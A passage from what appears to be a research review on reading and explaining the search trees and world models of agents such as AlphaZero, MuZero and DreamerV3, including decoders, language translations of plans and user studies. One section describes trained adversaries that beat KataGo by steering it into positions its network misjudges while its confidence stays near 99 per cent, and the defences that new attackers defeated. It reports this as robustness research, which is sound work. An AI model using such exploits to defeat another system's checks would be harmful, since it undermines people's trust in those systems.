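$$g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma\big(Q(a)\big)$$

The first is the random number from the draw, and $\sigma$ rescales the mean value so that it counts for more as visits accumulate. In their Go evaluations, Danihelka and colleagues set the random number to zero, which makes the choice easier to explain. In training, a good move may be missing from the tree because the draw left it out. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that the training targets come from the values rather than the visit counts. Below the root, the basic version of Gumbel MuZero keeps the old selection rule, so an observer can read the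 counts there in the usual way.

Frankston and Howard's program goes further and allocates simulations in proportion to the prior at every node. This makes it more than 40 times faster in some searches, but the visit counts then reflect only the prior, not the search's evaluation of the moves. In their toy example, going left earns 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. With a uniform prior, the program gives the two first moves 501 simulations each. It then works back from the ends of the tree, using the optimisation formula above, and gives going right a probability of 98.4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the visit counts would conclude that the program was undecided.

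In *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a branch can stand for several actions in a row. The visit count for a single action includes the visits to any longer sequence that starts with it, so adding the two counts together would count some simulations twice.

### Statistics that help to explain a choice

The standard numbers show that a program preferred a move but often give little idea why. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) propose looking for further clues in techniques that programmers already use to improve the search, in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*. These techniques don't need expert knowledge of the game. The searches they studied evaluate a position by playing simulated games from it, which produces plenty of data about individual moves.

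| Technique | What it records | What it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Move-average sampling (MAST) | A move's average result wherever it occurred | Whether the move is good in general or only here |
| N-gram selection (NST) | Average results of short sequences of moves | Whether the move is a good reply to the last one |
| RAVE and GRAVE | Results of games in which the move came at any later point | Whether this evidence changed the choice |
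| Score-bounded search | The best and worst results still possible | Whether a win, a loss or a forced move is proven |
| Proof-number search | The estimated work needed to prove a result | Which player is closer to a proven win |

Kowalski and colleagues added most of these to a program in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. One example comes from Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to reach the far side. The program spent 5,146 of its 7,351 simulations on a move with a poor average across all the simulated games, 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.72 when the move directly followed the opponent's last one. So the program had found a strong reply, which an observer couldn't have learned from the move's visit count and mean value.

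Another Breakthrough position shows why proofs are useful. The chosen move had a mean value of 0.46, equivalent to winning about 73 per cent of the time, but the search had already proved that the move would win in two turns. The mean still included simulations from before the proof.

In one position from Gomoku (a game of five in a row), the program chose a move with an estimated 55 per cent chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates, including one at 100 per cent. The automatic explanation attributes the choice to the slightly worse GRAVE scores of those moves. It also describes 89 moves as "highly likely win" in a position that it calls balanced, probably because the search had tried many of them only once or twice. A move that wins its only simulation gets an estimate of 100 per cent. An explanation that left out the visit counts would badly mislead the user about the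 position. Kowalski and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and illustrate it with selected positions, but they do not test whether it helps people.

### Finding concepts in the preferred lines

Rejected lines can also help researchers find out what a network has learned. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) compared the line AlphaZero preferred in a chess position with worse lines from the same tree. If the preferred line shows more of some quality, such as piece activity, at every step, that quality may be part of the reason for the plan.

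They looked for such qualities as directions in the network's internal activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a worse one. The method finds a vector $v$ by solving

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute entries of $v$ keeps most of them at zero, so the concept involves few parts of the network. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that *prevent* something, such as the loss of a piece. They leave out pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the program's choice between them may be arbitrary.

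Many vectors might satisfy these conditions without being interesting, so the team kept only concepts that helped another AI agent learn and that seemed to be absent from human games. In one example, most players would continue attacking Black's king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board, which is slow but keeps the advantage.

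The team then tested the concepts on four leading grandmasters, who solved puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the earlier preprint (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles and that all four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. This is good evidence that the search lines contain something strong players can learn from. It is weaker evidence that the vectors captured AlphaZero's reasons, because the players studied the moves, not the vectors, and were scored on agreement with AlphaZero. Four players are also too few to rule out the effect of practice.

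### A legible tree can be wrong

KataGo is an open-source Go program that searches in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues trained opponents to beat it. Their strongest one won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. This opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by leading it into a type of position that KataGo's network misjudges.

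In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. An observer would have seen legal positions and a value close to 1 almost until the end. The high visit counts would have been misleading, because averaging thousands of evaluations doesn't remove an error they share. The expected replies wouldn't have helped much either, since they come from KataGo's own policy network and this opponent played very differently.

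More search helped KataGo, but at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Its evaluations of the decisive positions became more accurate with more search. In some games, its estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss, which could have warned an observer, though late in the game.

Checking the estimate against another program wouldn't be a complete safeguard. Without further training, the same opponent won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. A person might be a better check. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that amateurs easily learn to handle these positions. Because the nodes are real positions, a Go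 player could set them up and notice that the program's estimate made no sense.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this type. That stopped the original opponent almost completely, but the opponent began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others: alternating nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender, and replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of image-processing network.

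| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with extra training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with extra training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with extra training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table failed against a new attacker, but the rows don't rank the defences because the attackers had different amounts of training. Still, attacks required more compute than before, and search became more useful to the defender. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defended program used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096.

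The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

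## What does the tree show when the model is learned?

MuZero's search tree records the same statistics as AlphaZero's, along with a predicted reward for each action, but its nodes hold latent states instead of positions. An observer can read the actions and the numbers directly, but not the situation each node represents.

The tree may also contain events that could never happen. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and stop when the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero uses learned networks for all three inside the tree. The program excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the environment for the legal ones. Further down, it relies on the policy network to give a low prior to moves that never occurred in its training games. The search also doesn't stop when a game ends, so it can continue past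 checkmate. The value network should then keep predicting the same result, because training treats a finished game as a state that repeats indefinitely.

In a board game, an observer can learn a lot by replaying the tree's action labels on a real board, which shows where a move is illegal or the game has ended. For an Atari game, the observer would have to save the game's state and run the emulator forward. There is no equivalent for a robot in a kitchen. Even when replay is possible, it shows what the moves would really lead to, whereas MuZero chose its action using latent states. The observer needs a decoder to find where those states differ from the real outcomes.

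### Adding a decoder

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku on a 15×15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder reverses the operations of the encoder and learns together with the rest of the agent. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

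The first term is MuZero's usual loss. The decoder term measures the difference between real and decoded observations for the present step and the next five steps that the dynamics network predicts. The consistency term pulls each predicted latent state towards the one the encoder computes from the real observation at that step. For the board games, the team set the decoder weight $\lambda_d$ to 1 and left out the consistency term. For the Atari games, whose images are harder to reconstruct, they set the decoder weight to 25 and the consistency weight to 1.

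They also trained an agent for each game without a decoder, to see whether the addition affected play:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (average score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (average score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (average score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on overall strength, which seems right. When they trained Go agents with eight combinations of the two weights, the agents' ratings on the Elo scale ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend. A lead of 89 points, which corresponds to scoring about 62 per cent against the weaker player, therefore means little for one agent, and most of the differences in the table may be noise.

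### A decoded Gomoku tree

The team then decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree and compared each decoded board with the true one. Of the ten nodes they show, the five valid ones have accurate decoded boards and the five invalid ones have blurred boards. One of the invalid nodes follows an illegal move onto an occupied point, and the other four come after the end of the game.

An earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), gives the numbers for each node, with values from Black's point of view. The illegal move has a value of 0.913, higher than the root's 0.849, so someone reading only the values would take it for a good continuation for Black. The problem shows in the move's prior of 0.0005, which is about a ninth of what it would get if the policy network spread its probability evenly over the 225 points of the board.

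In the nodes beyond the end of the game, the priors lie between 0.0048 and 0.0100. This is close to the 0.0044 that each move would get from an even split, so the policy network spreads probability fairly evenly across moves. The values of these nodes are all above 0.99. In one of them, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the value still correctly shows a win for Black.

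To see how long this lasts, Guei and colleagues ran the dynamics network for 100 steps past the end of 500 games. The predicted result stayed accurate for about ten steps and then deteriorated. Nodes past the end of the game are common in late positions, where few valid moves remain and the search has little else to explore, and larger searches contain a higher proportion of them. An observer should therefore cut the principal variation at the first position where the game is over, because the later moves are meaningless even if their values are correct. The visit count of a winning move may also include many simulations that continued into these impossible positions.

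Guei and colleagues take the blurred boards as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with the invalid states. The blur could equally come from the decoder, which was trained on games the agent played and has no real board to match after an illegal move. At nodes just past the end of the game, the decoded boards are blurred, but the latent states still carry the correct result. Blur is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a node's value, though it is a good reason to check whether the node is valid under the rules.

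### What happens to Atari frames

The decoder does worse on Atari games. Guei and colleagues first tested it on latent states straight from the encoder, with no prediction involved. In situations from the end of training, the decoder got the outlines of most objects right, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred, the ball in Pong was faint, and the ball in Breakout was missing.

They also gave the finished agents situations from the start of training, which a skilled player rarely gets into. In the decoded images, the bricks in Breakout, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong could be blurred or missing, and even the board games showed stones in the wrong places. This makes it harder to catch mistakes early, since an agent is more likely to make them in unfamiliar situations.

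Prediction adds further errors. The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were still clear after a few predicted steps but blurred after 20. In the Atari games, the score display and moving objects, such as the paddle in Breakout, blurred. The team also projected whole games onto a few dimensions and plotted their paths. For the board games, the path of the decoded observations stayed close to the real one even when the dynamics network predicted everything from the first move. For the Atari games, it stayed close when the network predicted five steps ahead, which is as far as the agents predicted in training, but not when it predicted from the start.

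In Go and Gomoku, the errors in the latent states, policies and values rise and fall from move to move because the model predicts the first player's moves better than the second player's. An observer comparing two branches should therefore check that they end with the same player to move.

The clarity of the pictures depends heavily on the training weights. In Breakout, the decoded frames were mostly wrong with a decoder weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. Adding the consistency term also made them much clearer. But high decoder weights sometimes caused sudden jumps in the decoder loss that damaged both the pictures and the play, so the team limited the size of the decoder's training updates.

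### Does the agent know where the ball is?

The agent's latent state very likely contains the ball, even though the decoder's output doesn't show it, because the agent scores well at Breakout. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists average Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human player. The agent with the decoder averaged 359.

That score is evidence about the latent state because MuZero's search doesn't use the screen again after the encoding step. If the latent state at the root were the same wherever the ball was, the program would play the same way wherever the ball was, and it would soon miss. MuZero also samples its actions, which would quickly disrupt a memorised routine. Such a routine would otherwise be possible in principle, since Breakout is deterministic.

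So the latent state must hold something about the ball, though not necessarily its position. It might encode only that the ball will come down to the left of the paddle, which would be enough to choose the next move but not to draw the ball in the right place.

Omitting the ball also adds little to the decoder's loss, because the ball covers only a few of the 9,216 pixels in the reduced frame. The tests with different decoder weights show that picture quality is a poor guide to skill. With the consistency term on, the Breakout agents with weights of 1 and 15 scored 384 and 382, although their pictures were mostly wrong. The agents with weights of 25 and 35 had much better pictures, but both scored 359. Similarly, the highest-rated of the eight Go agents had a weight of 0.1, although decoders with weights below 1 misplaced stones in a *ko*, a situation in which the rules forbid a player from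 recapturing immediately and repeating the position.

The evidence therefore favours a weak decoder over a hidden state that lacks the ball's position, but only at the root of the tree. Good play is much weaker evidence that the *predicted* states track the ball, because the agent may not need them to. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. An agent could lose track of the ball two steps into every branch and still score well, as long as the policy network reacts correctly to each new frame. The direct test would be to train a probe to read the ball's position from the predicted states, which others could do because Guei and colleagues have published their trained models and code.

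### How averaging hides errors

It is odd that MuZero plays so well if its predicted states get worse with every step. Guei and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the search averages value estimates from many nodes, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

They tested this along the course of recorded games. For each starting point $t$, they took $N$ consecutive value estimates that relied on the dynamics network and compared their average with that of the estimates for the same moments from real observations:

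$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v^{(n)}_{t+n-1} \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_{t+n-1}$$

The superscript $(n)$ marks an estimate made after $n$ predicted steps. The team used $N$ = 1, 15 and 30. In Go and Gomoku, these values match the average depths of trees with one, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations, respectively.

In Go, averaging 15 or 30 values gave a much lower error than using single values, and Gomoku was similar. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, which suggests that the model's values there are consistently too high or consistently too low.

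The arithmetic explains the contrast. If each estimate is the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, the average of $n$ estimates is

$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

When the search averages 25 independent errors with a typical size of 0.3, the error shrinks to about 0.06, but an error of 0.3 shared by all 25 stays at 0.3. Guei and colleagues argue that a search can still settle on the best move if the average error shrinks towards zero, but they assume, based on these measurements, that it does.

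The comparison uses the agent's own value network on both sides, so it would miss a mistake the network makes about both real and predicted states, the kind of shared error that misled KataGo. The test also follows only moves the agent played, so its results may not hold for the many moves in a tree that the agent would never play.

Averaging also changes how an observer should read a rejected move. A sudden drop in value later in the line of play usually shows what is wrong with the move in AlphaZero's tree, but in MuZero's it may be a prediction error. The observer should therefore check whether the neighbouring nodes drop too.

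### When more search makes things worse

Averaging isn't enough to make every search work well. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move in trained agents. Play kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku and stayed near perfect in Pong. It got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once searches reached thousands of simulations, possibly because value errors from long predictions had accumulated.

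Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in the original MuZero. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as with the exact rules, even when it searched for 100 times as long as in training. Across the Atari games, scores rose until about 100 simulations and then fell slightly.

Search errors can come from the policy and value networks as well as the learned model. Hamrick and colleagues tested agents in unfamiliar mazes in Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman. Performance fell sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but began to fall only at 3,125 with an exact simulator. The remaining errors must come from the policy and value networks, which had not seen such mazes either.

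Running more simulations on a branch with too few visits works well for AlphaZero, but it is less reliable with a learned model because the extra simulations may reach states where the model's predictions are poor. If the branch's value keeps drifting as the search deepens, the observer should replay the moves in the real game where possible.

### The rejected branches are the least reliable

The alternatives that the agent turned down are the parts of the tree that a learned model predicts worst.

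He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. From many starting states, they tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and compared the reward that the model predicted with the real one. In all three tasks, the error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. The model had learned from the agent's own behaviour, which rarely included those sequences.

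The policy prior protects the agent from this weakness by steering the search towards familiar actions. To isolate what the model contributed, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model. When they also replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. Even with the normal prior, planning in Breakout did no better than the policy network alone. This is further reason to doubt that good play in Breakout depends on accurate predictions deep in the tree.

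A low value on a rejected move can therefore mean that the move is bad, or that the agent has rarely seen what follows it. In the second case, both the predicted position and its evaluation may be wrong, and a decoder has usually been trained least on these states.

### Is it still the same agent?

Training a decoder together with the agent changes the agent, because the decoder's error signal pushes the latent states to keep details that MuZero could otherwise drop. The decoded Gomoku tree comes from an agent trained this way, and an ordinary MuZero agent may represent the same position differently.

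Hamrick and colleagues had already measured some of the effects in 2020, when they added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments. Final performance was much the same, but the model became more accurate, and in four of the five environments the agent began to improve sooner. The clearest change came in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum. A variant that used search only to compute its training targets learned to earn reward there only with the reconstruction loss.

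So similar scores don't show that two agents plan alike. Guei and colleagues compare only the agents' scores. A better comparison would give both agents the same positions and check how often their moves and visit counts agree.

An alternative is to freeze a finished agent and then train a decoder. Ye and colleagues did this with EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns Atari games from about two hours of play. Freezing the agent keeps it unchanged, but the decoder may not work on the states in its tree. Their decoder worked well on latent states from the encoder whether or not the agent had trained with a consistency loss, but it produced recognisable images from predicted states only if the agent had.

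De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) show a likely reason in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained agents with latent states of only four or eight numbers on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They then plotted the same successful run twice, first by encoding every real observation, and then by encoding only the first observation and letting the dynamics network predict the later latent states. The two paths ran through different regions of the latent space, and MuZero's loss does not require them to match.

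The predictions were still useful, since the agents kept solving the task when they saw only every tenth observation and relied on the model in between. An agent can therefore use a predicted state even when a decoder trained only on encoded states can't turn it into a recognizable picture. If the pictures decoded from a frozen MuZero agent turn to noise after the root, the observer shouldn't conclude that the agent's predictions are noise.

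Training a gradient-blocked decoder on predicted states as well as encoded ones would avoid part of this problem, because most states in the tree are predicted. But there would be no real images to train it on for illegal moves, and the decoder couldn't recover details that the agent had discarded.

### Trees made of objects

Some recent work changes what a node contains. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) introduces ObjectZero, in which each node holds a set of vectors called *slots*, ideally one for each object in the scene. The dynamics network uses the action and all the slots to predict how each slot will change. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also combines object-based models with tree search.

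In two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target among distractors and lifting a block, ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZero V2, which uses a single latent state for the whole scene. The benefit to an observer is unproven, because Vakhitov and colleagues show which part of a real image each slot covers but don't decode the slots that the search predicts. Decoding them could let an observer follow one object down a branch and find the step at which the model lost it, instead of searching a blurred frame for a few missing pixels.

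ObjectZero trains its slot encoder to find objects in images collected by a random policy, then freezes it. If the encoder misses a small object, or one that appears only in skilled play, that object will be absent from every node of the tree, and the agent's later training can't add it. Vakhitov and colleagues say the difficulty of separating realistic scenes into objects is a major barrier to using the method outside simulation.

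## Can the plan be put into words, and does that help people?

A sentence describing the plan is often quicker to check than 16 decoded frames or a tree with thousands of nodes. But the sentence can omit something without any visible sign, whereas an object missing from a decoded frame sometimes leaves a blur.

### Translating an imagined rollout

Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, trained a transformer to translate DreamerV3's imagined rollouts into English, a method they call Somniloquy. They argue that a list of planned actions would not be enough. If a household robot says only that it will wipe the table, its owner can't tell whether its model predicts any objects on the table or what will happen to them.

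The transformer takes a sequence of latent states and produces a description word by word. It learns from a *narrator*, a hand-written program that looks up the true state of the simulator and describes what happened according to fixed rules. The narrator is necessary only for training and testing. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}},$$

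where the first term is Dreamer's usual loss and the second is low when the transformer gives a high probability to the narrator's words. By default, the translation error also shapes the latent states, so the translated agent is not quite the agent that Dreamer alone would have produced. Blocking the gradients avoids this, and the translations were about as good.

To test the translations, Barker and Leonetti put a 16-step plan into words, carried it out in the simulator, and had the narrator describe what happened. They compared the two descriptions using BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. They ran this test in Crafter and in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D home simulator, where the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object in a kitchen. The scores were consistently high in Crafter. In the kitchen they were good, but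 lower and more variable during training.

These results come from familiar places. Each Crafter agent trained and took its tests in a single generated world, so the scores don't show how well the translations would hold up in a new one. BLEU-4 is also a forgiving measure of a plan. Suppose the translation is "I will walk to the counter and pick up the apple", but the robot picks up the knife. Only one word in eleven is wrong, and the score is

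$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89.$$

An observer who cares about knives would learn more from a count of how often the translation names the right object. The score also doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from the translation or the world model.

The translations can include only what the narrator's rules cover. If the rules leave out whether a cup is full, no translation will mention it, even if the latent state holds that information. The transformer learns from posterior states, because its examples come from recorded play, but a plan consists of prior states. The two probably match less well in situations the agent has rarely encountered.

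A single translation can't describe a plan with several possible outcomes, so Barker and Leonetti built a small grid world with teleporters that send the agent to a random destination. They translated 30 sampled plans from each starting state and compared each destination's frequency in the translations with its true probability. They conclude that the translations capture the randomness "somewhat accurately". Some of the error is sampling noise, because with 30 samples and two equally likely destinations, even a perfect model and translator would be off by about 7 percentage points on average.

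Barker and Leonetti also used the translations to train policies inside a frozen world model, rewarding them when the translation contained a written goal, such as going to the red key. All four policies reached their goals every time in the real environment. However, a policy trained like this has learned to produce latent states that translate into the right words, so a reassuring translation is weaker evidence than it would be without that training, much as the missing fireballs were weak evidence in Ha and Schmidhuber's dream. Only the runs in the real environment could confirm that the policies reached their goals.

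### Fitting a language model to a frozen world model

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a DreamerV3 world model on recordings of a robot arm, froze it, and then fitted an existing vision-language model with 11 billion parameters to its latent states. Freezing the world model keeps the vision-language model from altering the predictions it describes. The team wrote the training descriptions by hand instead of using a rule-based narrator.

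The robot's policy proposes 100 action plans, which a program groups into six. For each of the six, the world model predicts a sequence of latent states, and the language model describes it, for example as the robot grasping the cup by the handle. The language model then chooses the plan whose description best fits the instruction. Members of the team judged how often the descriptions were right in two tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of crisps:

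| What the language model received | Fine-tuned for the task | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent states | Yes | 82% |
| Latent states encoded from the real future | Yes | 85% |
| Current image and planned actions as text | Yes | 37% |
| Images decoded from the predictions | No | 35% |
| Real images of the future | No | 52% |

The comparison between 82 and 37 per cent tests the value of the world model's predictions, because both models had the same fine-tuning data and only one had the predictions. The comparison between 82 and 35 per cent doesn't show that latent states are easier to describe than pictures, because the team gave the decoded images to a different model, GPT-4o, without fine-tuning it. GPT-4o scored only 52 per cent even with real images.

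Choosing plans in this way raised the robot's success rate from between 10 and 30 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent on three tasks. A simpler classifier, which labelled the predicted latent states as success or failure without using words, did just as well. But when the team changed the instructions, for instance by adding that the cup's handle was covered in oil, the classifier succeeded in 0 to 20 per cent of trials, while the system that used descriptions succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent. These figures are rough, with only 20 trials per condition, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Words seem to help because a reader can judge the same description against a new goal.

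In this system, though, the reader is a language model, not a person. It also receives only the most likely future for each plan, so the description would normally leave out a one in ten chance of dropping the cup.

A separate model can also describe the future without using the agent's own forecasts. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict outcomes from an ordinary policy's latent state and planned actions, with no world model. It labelled action sequences as helpful or harmful with 91.4 per cent accuracy, and using it to reject bad ones raised success rates by 9.3 percentage points on average. This makes it a useful safety filter, but the added language model makes the forecast, so the text doesn't show what the policy expects. A user who sees only the text can't tell that the forecast came from a separate model.

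### Asking a search tree questions

For a search tree, the difficulty is choosing which of the recorded numbers answer a person's question. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built an explainer for a program that assigns passengers to minibuses. A dispatcher fills in a template, such as a question about whether a passenger will arrive late, and the explainer converts it into a logical formula:

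$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated arrival time, $t_d$ is the requested arrival time and $t_a$ is the permitted delay. $A$ means "on every branch" and $G$ means "at every point along the branch". A program checks the formula against the states in the tree, records each violation and inserts the results into a prewritten template. In the paper's example, the dispatcher learns that the passenger might arrive 19 to 27 minutes late, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. If the question concerns an option that the search barely explored, the program first extends that part of the tree.

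No language model writes the answer, so the explainer can't invent a number. But the search visits promising branches more often than others, so a share of the states in the tree is not a probability. The formula also fails if any explored state violates it, even one on a branch the planner would never choose.

Prepared texts cover only the questions that their designers foresaw. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, describe a system that lets users ask questions in their own words. One language model sorts the question into one of 26 types, another writes the logic formula, a program evaluates the formula on the search tree, and a language model phrases the result. An automatic check rated 68 per cent of the system's first answers to 620 test questions as factually consistent when it used Llama 3.1, compared with 26 per cent for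 Llama 3.1 alone. With a GPT model, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent. The team doesn't say whether the plain models could see the tree, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the logic.

Lu and colleagues removed the formulas. Their language model first works out which state and action a question refers to. A rule-based check, with a person involved, then determines whether the tree holds enough evidence. The language model later writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks recorded in the tree. They tested this on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The evidence check was right every time, but the language model identified the wrong action in six of the questions, which can produce an answer that quotes the tree accurately but describes the wrong move.

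The sample answer from Lu and colleagues shows another way an explanation can go wrong. The stated reason for the agent's move left is that moving down was riskier, but the answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 per cent and, a few lines later, as 78.4 per cent. It gives the risk of moving left as 58.4 per cent, so if the lower figure for moving down were right, down would have been the safer choice and the explanation would be wrong. The answer also leaves out the fourth possible move, up. They checked whether answers mentioned the key evidence, which 15 of 21 did, but that check can't detect wrong figures.

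The steps done outside the language model are therefore what tie an answer to the search. A program should look up every number in the saved tree and insert it into the text, or at least compare each number in the finished answer with the tree. The user should also see which state and action the system took the question to be about. These steps don't make the search itself correct. A faithful explainer attached to KataGo would have reported KataGo's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of winning in games that it was about to lose.

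### Do people understand more, or just like it more?

In five scenarios, 82 participants rated the 2024 minibus explainer's written explanations against a map and a drawing of the search tree. About 40 per cent of the participants knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search. The written explanations got the best average ratings for being understandable, satisfying and complete, and for helping people judge the planner's reliability. Even participants who knew the algorithm preferred them to the drawing. But the participants did not have to find a mistake or predict what the planner would do.

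Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports a study in which 231 participants saw the policy of a simulated self-driving car as text, a program or a decision tree. All the formats were consistent with the policy. Participants found text significantly easier to use than the decision tree, but they predicted the car's next actions significantly better from the tree.

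Singh and colleagues did test what people understood, using pictures instead of words. They gave DreamerV3 a *reverse world model*, trained on the same recordings as the ordinary world model but in reverse order. Given a state and the action that led to it, the reverse model predicts the state before. Suppose a user expected the robot to pick up a cup. The ordinary model predicts the result of picking it up, and the reverse model works back from that result to a scene in which the robot would have picked up the cup.

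The team recruited 70 people online and showed them a robot failing to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. All participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. Thirty-seven participants also saw, with each snapshot, a generated picture of what the robot's model would have needed the world to look like. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

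| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| An essential object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| An essential object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The pictures helped in every scenario, and participants who had them reported less mental effort without taking significantly longer. This is the best evidence here that a world model's predictions can help people who aren't experts. The overall comparison treats each person's four answers as independent, but the differences are also significant within each scenario.

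It is less certain how far the result applies to other agents, because Singh and colleagues made theirs brittle on purpose. They trained each of four agents in one unchanging environment and then moved, blocked or removed something. The reverse model was trained only on the original layout, so its pictures probably showed something close to that layout, and the participants' task was close to spotting what had changed. A plain picture of the training environment might have helped just as much, but no group received one. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens would have no single layout for people to compare with.

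The pictures also don't prove what the policy would have done. The reverse model generates a plausible earlier scene. An easy check would be to feed that scene back to the policy and see whether it chooses the expected action, but the team doesn't report doing this.

Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust ($p \approx 0.034$). This is hard to call a benefit on its own, because every participant had just watched the robot fail four times. The questionnaire also asked about trust in "the tool", which some people may have taken to mean the error report rather than the robot. Most importantly, nobody saw a false explanation, so a convincing but wrong picture might have raised trust by the same amount, which would make the increase a danger.

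### Catching a bad plan beforehand

Singh's participants knew that something had gone wrong and had to work out what it was. Most plans reviewed before they run have nothing wrong with them, so the reviewer has to decide whether there is a problem at all.

Studies where people inspected predicted futures in a search tree come closer to this. In Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, five people who had built or designed the system spent about four hours looking for errors in an agent that plays a strategy game. The agent searches two moves ahead with a learned model, and each full tree ends in up to 3,000 predicted states. These states are readable descriptions of the game that give the health of each base and the number of troops, unlike MuZero's latent states.

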